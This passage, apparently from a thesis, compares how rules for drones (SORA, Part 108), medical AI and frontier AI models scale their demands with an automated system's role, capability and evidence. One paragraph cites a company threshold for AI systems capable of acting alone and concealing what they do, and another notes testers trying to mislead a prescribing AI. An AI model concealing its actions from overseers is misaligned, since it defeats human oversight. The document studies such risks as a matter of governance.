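The ground score depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density below. A drone up to 3 metres across with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second scores 3 over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in population density adds a point, as does each larger class of drone. The operator has to base the score on the most crowded part of the route and the drone's maximum speed, even for a slow flight. Speed is the only measure of capability in the score, and a higher top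 speed makes the score worse.

Operators can subtract points for measures that protect people, such as a parachute. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. If the final score is above 7, the flight is outside SORA and normally needs the certified category.

Air risk ranges from class a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to class d, where drones are most likely to meet them. The class depends on factors such as altitude, nearby airports and whether the drone is over a town or the countryside.

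A ground score of 2 or less gives SAIL I, and each further point raises the level by one, up to VI at a score of 7. Air class a gives SAIL I, b gives II, c gives IV and d gives VI. The flight gets the higher of the two levels.

Suppose a company has a 20 kg drone that is 2.5 metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second. It flies the drone out of sight at low altitude, first over farmland and then over a city.

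| | Farmland | City |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 10 | 10,000 |
| Initial ground score | 4 | 7 |
| Credit for people sheltered by buildings | None | 1 point |
| Final ground score | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| SAIL | III | V |
| Tolerable loss of control | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
| Evidence for the design | Designer's statement | Type certificate from EASA |

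The drone and its software are the same on both flights. A better autopilot wouldn't change either flight's SAIL, though it would make the requirements easier to meet.

The company could lower the city flight's SAIL by making a crash less harmful. A parachute that cuts the risk to people by 90% would reduce the ground score to 5 and the SAIL to IV. One that cuts it by 99% would reduce the score to 4, but the SAIL would stay at IV because of the air risk.

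### From a fixed target to stricter demands

EASA aims for drones to cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that they endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. The target is the same everywhere, but a drone flying over a city must lose control less often to meet it, because a crash there would endanger more people.

SORA assumes that a crash by a drone of this size would kill most people who are in the open within an area of 65 square metres. If it killed all of them, the expected number of deaths per flight hour would be

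loss-of-control rate × people per square metre × 65 × share of people outdoors

Over the farmland, counting everyone as outdoors, this is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ × 65 × 1 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷

Over the city, where SORA assumes that about 10% of people are outdoors, it is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 65 × 0.1 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷

Both come to 0.65 deaths per million hours. The city has 1,000 times as many people per square kilometre, and 100 times as many in the open, so the drone can lose control only one-hundredth as often there. A rule can therefore target parity with existing aircraft and still require greater reliability from the same machine when more people are exposed to its failures.

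SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and design. The SAIL sets the robustness required for each one. Robustness combines integrity, which is how well a measure reduces risk, with assurance, which is how certain it is that the measure works. The lower of the two determines the robustness level. An excellent parachute supported only by its manufacturer's claims therefore has low robustness and receives no credit.

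| SAIL | No proof required | Low robustness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 objectives | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

For some objectives, a higher SAIL changes only the proof required. Crews, for example, have to learn the same subjects at every SAIL. At SAIL I or II, the operator only has to declare that it has trained them. At III or IV, it must have a syllabus and evidence of the training. At V or VI, the authority or a body it appoints approves the syllabus and checks the crew's skills.

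For others, the drone itself may have to change. At SAIL III, designers have to minimise the hazards from failures that will probably happen during a drone's life. At SAIL V, they also have to ensure that no single failure can be catastrophic, and the drone needs a radio link on licensed frequencies.

### Earning a larger role

Operators can meet some of the objectives with test flights. EASA asks for at least 30 hours without a loss of control for SAIL I, 300 for II and 3,000 for III. These figures follow the 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests at 95% confidence. The same rule would require 300,000 hours for the city flight, or 34 years of continuous flying by one drone. EASA doesn't consider this method feasible for SAIL IV and above, so the evidence has to come mainly from analysis, design standards and outside checks.

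An operator with a good record can also get permission for more dangerous flights. In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it could fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, if nothing else about the operation changes. It must also show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them.

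A larger role requires stronger proof from the operator. The operating record supplies that proof and doesn't lower the requirement, as under the ETOPS rules for twin-engine airliners.

SORA is weaker on reach because its target is a rate per flight hour, so the tolerable number of deaths grows with the fleet. Suppose drones fly eight hours a day and cause one death per million hours. A fleet of 100 would kill someone about once every three and a half years, while a fleet of 10,000 would kill about 29 people a year. Some of those flights would replace van deliveries, which also kill people, but SORA doesn't count the deaths this would prevent either.

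For drones that fly together, as in light shows, EASA recommends looking for faults that could affect many drones at once. It leaves collisions between drones to future versions of its guidance.

### How much rests on judgement

Critics often say that SORA's scores look more precise than they are. EASA describes the air risk classes as qualitative and warns that the real collision risk in a particular place "could be much different". A national authority can raise the class if it thinks the standard one is too low. If it moved the farmland flight from class b to class c, perhaps because crop-spraying planes often work there, the SAIL would rise from III to IV. The drone's design would then need a verification report from EASA rather than just the designer's own statement.

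The ground score has a firmer basis. According to JARUS, version 2.5 recalculated the scoring table using quantitative methods. EUDronePort, a drone website, reports that a substantive revision of air risk must wait for later versions.

But the ground score also depends on assumptions. If 30% of the city's people were outdoors instead of 10%, the expected deaths would triple to about 2 per million hours, double the target. The score also rises in coarse steps, so the city flight would have the same initial score with almost 50,000 people per square kilometre as with 10,000, despite putting nearly five times as many people at risk. Basing the score on the most crowded part of the route compensates for some of this, since the drone will usually spend much of its time over fewer people.

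The link between the objectives and actual safety is the weakest part of this scheme. EASA bases the list of objectives on the experience of many experts and states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". Nobody can show by calculation that meeting 15 objectives at high robustness and two at medium reduces losses of control to one in 100,000 hours. The levels in DO-178C, the airliner software standard, have the same problem.

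The experts also include staff from drone companies such as Wing, DJI and Zipline, who worked on the document alongside regulators. They know a lot about how drones fail, but they have a stake in the result because their companies have to meet the requirements.

Some judgement is unavoidable when drones are new and accident data are scarce. SORA helps by dividing the judgement into steps, so an operator and an authority who disagree about a flight can see whether they disagree about the people below, the air traffic or the evidence.

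### The American rules

The US has relied mainly on keeping drones small and in sight. Part 107, the main rule for commercial drones, took effect in 2016 and covers drones of up to 55 pounds. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains that the rule originally allowed only daytime flights within the pilot's sight, with waivers for some other flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later allowed some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Most operators still need an individual waiver to fly out of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes this as a serious limitation after disasters, when inspections may cover dozens of miles.

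In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine. It would approve organisations instead of individual pilots and allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the limit in Part 107, according to the drone-software company AirData. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports. They couldn't carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

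The proposal has two kinds of approval, permits and certificates. A permit is easier to get but restricts the operation. For package delivery, it would allow at most 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each and keep them away from the most densely populated areas. A company that wanted to exceed those limits would need a certificate, which would bring more FAA oversight and require a safety management system.

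Unlike SORA, the fleet limit takes into account how many drones a company has. A company with 100 drones and one with 10,000 could fly the same model over the same suburb, but only the larger one would need a certificate. This makes sense if a shared software fault could bring down many drones at once, or if a poorly run company could do more harm with a larger fleet. Setting the limit at exactly 100 is harder to justify, since the 101st drone adds very little risk.

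The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. The rule would not apply around airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas.

Under SORA, a drone flying out of its operator's sight generally needs its own way of avoiding other aircraft, with stricter requirements where there is more traffic. The US proposal would shift part of the duty to avoid collisions to the pilots of crewed aircraft, who may struggle to see a small drone in time. This would make drone flights easier to approve without making drones better at avoiding collisions. Pilots could exempt themselves, though, by fitting a device that broadcasts their position, which would also help drones avoid them. A report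 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported that the FAA had already missed a 1 February deadline set by a presidential order. According to Ryan, the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and Congress's deadline was 7 December.

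### Autonomy in SORA

SORA has no score for autonomy, but it takes into account whether anyone is watching the drone. If the pilot or an observer can see the drone and the airspace around it, the air risk class usually drops by one, and they can be the means of avoiding other aircraft. Once the drone is out of sight, it gets the same SAIL whether a pilot steers it remotely or it flies itself.

This is partly reasonable, because SORA limits how often a flight may go out of control, whether the cause is the software, the pilot or anything else. Automation can also be safer. For example, an operator can get the full two-point credit for a parachute only if it opens automatically, since a person may react too slowly.

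However, removing the pilot can also remove a requirement. One of the 17 objectives is to protect the drone from its pilot's mistakes, and EASA doesn't apply it if the operator shows that no pilot is in the loop. This exemption is logical, but the SAIL doesn't rise to reflect that nobody can correct the software's mistakes. By contrast, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E sets stricter requirements for software that acts alone than for software that only advises a human operator.

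SORA's main protection against unpredictable software is containment, which keeps the drone inside its approved area or ends the flight if it leaves. How strong containment must be depends partly on how many people are nearby. For the farmland flight, a crowd of more than 40,000 within a kilometre of the approved area would raise the requirement from low to medium. Drones with a lower SAIL often need stronger containment because there is less evidence that they will stay under control. But containment doesn't help if the software makes a dangerous choice inside the approved area, such as landing on a road.

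### EASA's levels for machine learning

EASA's separate scheme for machine learning does grade autonomy. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) divides AI into three levels, each with two parts, according to how much authority people keep.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority people keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or interpret information | Full |
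| 1B | Helps a person decide what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with a person | Partial |
| 3A | Acts alone, but alerts a person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Acts alone without supervision | None |

EASA classifies AI applications as Level 1 (assistance), Level 2 (human-AI teaming) or Level 3 (advanced automation). The objectives a developer has to meet depend on the AI level and how critical the application is. A more critical application needs more rigorous evidence about the training data, the learning process and the tests. A higher AI level adds requirements for how people and the AI share information and tasks.

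Suppose the company adds an AI that chooses emergency landing sites. If it suggests a site to the remote pilot, it is Level 1B. If it lands the drone itself under the pilot's direction, it is Level 2A, and if it lands with nobody supervising, it is Level 3B. For a flight out of sight, the SAIL would be the same in all three cases, and a bad landing would do the same harm, but the AI scheme would treat them differently.

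This combination of criticality and authority is close to what the thesis recommends, but the detailed guidance stops before the highest levels of authority. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for AI rules based on this work, NPA 2025-07, which covers Levels 1 and 2, with Level 3 left for later. A developer of a Level 3 system therefore has no ready-made list of objectives to meet, although the aircraft would still need whatever approval its category requires.

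The levels also describe the role a developer intends people to have, which may differ from their role in practice. If remote pilots accept every landing site the AI suggests, a Level 1B system has almost as much influence over the landing as a Level 2A system.

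## Medical device rules based on what the output decides

Regulators of medical software also look at how much of the decision is left to a person. Their best-known scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories, I to IV, by how serious the patient's condition is and what the output is used for.

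According to a summary by the legal news site JD Supra, software informs a doctor if it lists treatment options or gathers relevant data. It drives care if it picks up early signs of a disease or helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. At the next level up, it diagnoses or treats the patient itself. A condition is critical if quick and accurate action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if timely treatment matters but the patient usually isn't in immediate danger.

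The table shows the grid, with the matching class under EU guidance in brackets.

| Patient's condition | Output informs | Output drives | Output diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II (IIa) | III (IIb) | IV (III) |
| Serious | I (IIa) | II (IIa) | III (IIb) |
| Not serious | I (IIa) | I (IIa) | II (IIa) |

Suppose an AI reads chest X-rays for an outpatient clinic, where most of the diseases it might find are serious but not urgent. If a radiologist also reads every film, the AI helps with the diagnosis and belongs in category II. If it clears normal films alone, it moves to category III. In an emergency department, where a film might show a collapsed lung, it would be in category III with the radiologist and category IV without. Removing the radiologist therefore raises the category by one, as does moving the AI from the clinic to the emergency department.

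FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains that the categories depend on how much harm wrong information could do. The AI's error rate doesn't affect the category, so an AI that misses 1 finding in 100 gets the same category as one that misses 1 in 10,000.

The category also doesn't depend on the number of patients or on how much clinicians rely on the AI. The AI stays in category II even if the clinic's radiologist starts signing whatever it suggests. IMDRF (2025) has since published a longer list of software features that can affect risk, with worked examples, which regulators can use to raise such points. The grid is only advice, and countries set their own classes.

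### American and European classes

US law has three classes of medical device. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, which need little or no review. Makers of class II devices, including most radiology software, usually have to show substantial equivalence to an existing product. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires them to prove that the device itself is safe and effective.

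A new kind of device has no existing device to be equivalent to, so it starts in class III. If its risks are moderate, the FDA can move it to class II through the De Novo process. The agency then writes "special controls" that every later device of that kind has to meet. Autonomy can affect the FDA's view of the risks, but the classes have no separate scale for it.

Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, software is in class IIa if doctors use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier has to check products in all three classes before they go on sale.

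Read literally, Rule 11 bases the class on the decision, regardless of how much the software contributes to it, so software that advises a doctor and software that reads scans alone could get the same class. EU guidance, updated in June 2025, addresses this by matching the classes to IMDRF's grid. The clinic's X-ray AI therefore moves from class IIa to IIb when the radiologist stops reading normal films. Oxipit's autonomous X-ray reader is certified as class IIb.

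Six of the nine boxes in the grid are IIa, though, so software that lists treatments for a mild rash needs a certifier, just like software that helps diagnose a serious disease. Manufacturers have long complained about this. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower classes, which requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Lower classes for software that only informs doctors about minor conditions would fit the grid well. The change would also affect how the AI Act applies, because the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs an outside certifier.

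### The first AI to diagnose without a doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. *Autonomous* here means that no doctor reviews the images during the visit, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The AI decides who needs to see a specialist but doesn't give a final diagnosis.

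The screening device has limited authority when it flags a patient, because a specialist will probably notice if that patient is healthy. But if it wrongly clears a sick patient, nobody may look at that patient's eyes again until the next screening.

The trial behind the decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs the AI analysed, after standardised training. For the answer key, certified photographers took wider images and scans of each retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The answer key therefore used information the AI didn't have, which avoids some of the problems with grading an AI against doctors who look at the same picture.

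The researchers set two main targets in advance. The AI had to catch more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of the others (specificity). Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, and it produced a result for 96.1% of patients.

The specificity was comfortably above the target, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 88.3% to 92.7%. The sensitivity was closer to its target. Only 198 patients had the disease, and the AI missed about 25 of them. The confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%.

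The FDA authorized its first autonomous diagnostic AI after a trial in which the system had to meet two fixed performance targets, but did not have to match doctors' performance.

Six weeks after authorising IDx-DR, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a device that only assists clinicians. It marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, but a clinician still has to read the film. Its maker submitted two studies of existing images. One measured the software's own accuracy on 1,000 X-rays, and the other had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without its help.

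The FDA put both devices in class II, but the maker of IDx-DR had to test its system on new patients, with the kind of clinic and staff that would use it. The FDA's special controls for such devices also require a training programme and tests of whether the training works. Training matters here because a clinic that relies on IDx-DR has no eye doctor to reject a blurred photograph, whereas a radiologist can reject a blurred X-ray. The evidence was therefore more rigorous for the device whose AI had the larger role, even within the same class, though two devices for different diseases can't prove a general rule.

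The demand for evidence continued after IDx-DR reached the market and other makers could claim equivalence to it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Most of the researchers work for the system's maker.

IDx-DR's maker ran another trial when it adapted its AI to a cheaper, handheld camera. The AI's role was the same, but its earlier results came from better pictures. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company paid for the trial at eight primary care sites in 2023, with the FDA advising on its design and endpoints.

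### Surgical robots

Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, modelled on the levels for cars. At level 0 the robot has no autonomy. At level 1 it assists while the surgeon controls every movement, as with the widely used da Vinci robot. At level 2 it can carry out particular subtasks under supervision, and at level 3 it can carry out a whole task while a surgeon watches and can step in. At level 4 it can do an entire procedure with little human involvement, and at level 5 with none.

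In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a similar scale to the 49 surgical robots they found that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 86% (about 42) were at level 1 and 6% (about 3) were at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports the same percentages.

The level 3 robots entered the market by the same routes as the level 1 robots, so autonomy by itself didn't put a robot in a higher class. But the review can't show how often autonomous robots face the strictest route, because Lee and colleagues reviewed robots that the FDA had "cleared." The FDA clears devices that are equivalent to older ones and "approves" those in class III.

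*Surgery 4.0* counts laser eye surgery, which was outside their sample, as level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In the US, these lasers are in class III and need premarket approval. The reason is probably the danger to patients' sight rather than the level, since the FDA approved the first ones in the 1990s, long before anyone proposed the levels.

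The levels also depend on who assigns them. *Surgery 4.0* puts robots that mill bone for joint implants at level 4, but the surgeon approves the plan beforehand and supervises the cutting, so the robots could equally be level 3. A technical report from the standards body IEC avoids this problem by splitting autonomy into four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The bone-milling robot executes a plan that a surgeon selected. If it could also change the plan during the operation, it would have much more authority, and a regulator would want different evidence, even if its level stayed the same.

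More autonomous robots haven't consistently faced stricter review. Yang and colleagues also saw a problem with the highest levels of autonomy, where a robot would be practising medicine as well as being a device. In the US, the FDA regulates devices, but the states license people to practise medicine, and one state has begun to let software do part of a doctor's job.

### Advice that needs no review

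Some recent changes loosen the rules. Under a 2016 US law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and if the professional can review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice itself.

In 2022, the FDA said that such software should generally offer a range of options, and that giving a single specific recommendation would make it a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

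A good argument for the change is that when a patient's infection has only one suitable treatment, requiring software to list two unsuitable ones as well helps nobody. The change wouldn't apply to the clinic's X-ray AI, because it analyses images.

But the relaxation depends on doctors checking the advice, and a single answer is easier to accept without checking than a list. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier. On IMDRF's grid, software that switches from listing treatments to recommending one probably moves from informing to driving. The maker can now make this change without showing the FDA a record of safe use in either role, or any measurement of how often doctors catch the software's mistakes.

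### Changes agreed in advance

A 2022 US law lets the FDA authorise future changes to a device along with the device itself. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that pass those tests without asking again.

The device has to stay within its intended use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave an example of a change that goes beyond that use, in which software that aids a diagnosis starts to make the diagnosis. Under a plan, the maker of the clinic's X-ray AI could retrain it for a new type of scanner and release it after the agreed tests, but couldn't change it from an adviser into the sole reader of the X-rays.

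This relaxation has the firmest basis of those in medicine. It removes a review for changes that do not alter the AI's role, and it requires new evidence for each change. Its weakness is that the maker runs the tests. If the maker tries ten versions that each fall just short of a target tested at 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A plan can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or by requiring new test films for each one.

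### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service charges patients $4 and covers about 190 medicines. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

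Doctors' checks are designed to thin out. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | When the AI's renewal goes to the pharmacy | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 250 patients | After a doctor has reviewed it | Every renewal |
| 2: next 1,000 patients | Immediately | Every renewal, afterwards |
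| 3: everyone after that | Immediately | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office has to approve the move to phase 2. This is an improvement because the list runs from vitamins to apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Under the original terms, 250 prescriptions, mostly for blood pressure tablets, could have been enough to let the AI renew blood thinners on its own. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

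By the summer, about seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nonalgorithmic reports figures that the company gave the state, which show that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and the AI completed fewer than 600. If each completed request was one prescription, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250 prescriptions. The first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the office. In late November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

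### What the first phase has shown

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the other 9%, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. The company quotes the 97% publicly, but 91% is the better measure of how often the AI and a doctor agree, because the second doctor saw only the disputed renewals and so could only raise the rate.

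The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a symptom it didn't ask about. They all worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

Most of the AI's other possible errors were on the safe side. It referred 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, and that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the AI.

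*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a kind of parity result, and it shows that the AI's judgement is fairly ordinary, but it is weak evidence about rare, dangerous mistakes. Under the 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests, even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1 in 83. Another 1,000 without a serious error would lower that limit to about 1 in 417.

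### Two different relaxations

The two steps in the Utah plan relax different safeguards. In phase 2, doctors review just as many renewals as in phase 1, but the AI has wider control authority because it can send a prescription before anyone has checked it. A review a few days later can still stop a patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but it can't undo a severe reaction to the first tablet.

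The evidence for this step is better than in many similar cases. In phase 1, the AI makes its recommendation before the doctor does, so the results describe the AI's own decisions, whereas the study behind Vara's certificate measured radiologists and AI together. But doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, which would inflate the phase 1 agreement rate.

Between phases 2 and 3, the AI's authority stays the same and doctors check less. This resembles the reduced inspection that factories earn with a good record, and it could be reasonable if the AI and its patients don't change. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A version that refers fewer patients to doctors is a different product, and the record of an earlier version that referred more would be a poor guide to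 how it performs. The agreement also has no equivalent of the factory rule that restores normal inspection after a single bad batch.

Sampling would also find rare errors slowly. Suppose that every month in phase 3, the AI handles 1,000 renewals and makes one dangerous mistake. Doctors will come across such a mistake about once every 10 months if they review 10% of renewals, and about once every 20 months if they review 5%. Pharmacists and patients might notice sooner, and the agreement lets both ask for a doctor.

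### Larger roles in later pilots

Utah's later pilots have firmer rules. According to a summary by the Utah Office of AI Policy, doctors must agree with Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first phase and 9 in the second. The required rate rises just as the AI starts to act before a doctor has reviewed the request, as the thesis recommends. Doctronic's original agreement includes how often doctors agree with its AI among the things to measure but sets no minimum. Its rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's test.

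Nolla Health's AI has a larger role, because it diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. The requirements are looser in some ways. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. The AI must reach 95% agreement before it can advance, according to the state's description. But two doctors have to approve each early prescription, and any severe reaction sends every case back to human review. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it can't treat severe acne, children or pregnant women.

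In IMDRF's grid, an AI that treats a condition that isn't serious belongs in category II, while one that renews heart medicine by itself would be in III or IV. Nolla's AI does more of the doctor's job than the renewal AI, but its mistakes do less harm. The Utah office states the principle as "the evidence we require rises with the risk".

Not everyone trusts Utah to apply such rules. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately and complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the state's terms are the main safeguard.

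Those terms put a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, but that doesn't mean the doctor has checked it. Doctronic's agreement suspends enforcement of several professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, though patients can still sue. The office nevertheless tells patients that the standards for these doctors are "untouched".

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who also advises Utah on these pilots, considers most of the medicines Doctronic renews low-risk. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she worries that approval for one use of AI quickly leads to many others. The state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's record would be weak evidence for any proposal in which the AI makes the diagnosis, because Doctronic renews prescriptions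 for conditions that a doctor has already diagnosed.

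## Rules for general-purpose AI triggered by measured capability

The rules for cars, drones and medical devices start from a known use, but general-purpose models don't have one. The same model may write a wedding speech, review a contract and answer a virologist's questions. Lawmakers and developers therefore grade these models mainly by what they can do. A capability threshold is a measured or predicted ability that triggers extra safeguards or scrutiny.

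Some of the harms can also happen without a sale. Thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it for sensitive work inside the company months before release. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would come too late in both cases.

### Training compute as a first filter

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the first trigger in law is the amount of computation used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must run tests on it, including adversarial ones, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

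A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A developer can do this sum before spending any money on training.

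But the threshold soon becomes outdated. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about 10²⁴ in two years, and an equally capable model would fall below the threshold. The EU law allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model doesn't. One ground for designation is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

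Under SB 53, a developer that exceeds a compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain what thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds, so each company chooses its own.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

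Companies began writing such frameworks before the law required them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the general method, in which developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, then test for them. The table compares the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

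| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low or moderate resources cause severe harm | None in that version |

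OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches its lower threshold, "High", and also during development if the model reaches the higher one, "Critical". Google DeepMind adds "alert thresholds", which its tests should detect before a model reaches the dangerous level, so that there is time to prepare.

Under these rules, matching human performance triggers stricter safeguards, whereas advocates of a human-parity standard in driving or radiology expect it to loosen requirements. The safeguards tighten because a shortage of skilled people was part of what limited the danger. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is met when a model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Another of its thresholds is met when models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

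One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on a system's role as well as its capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately good at acting alone and concealing what they do. A company could stay below this threshold by giving a very capable model less access, as the thesis would recommend.

Crossing a capability threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. The company's earlier policy promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has listed the company's own plans separately from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. That worry is reasonable,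 but under the new policy the stricter recommendations may go unfollowed just when a model becomes capable enough to need them.

### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold shows how the chain works. The Frontier Model Forum describes a suitable test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon. Only some have access to the model, and the difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much it helps.

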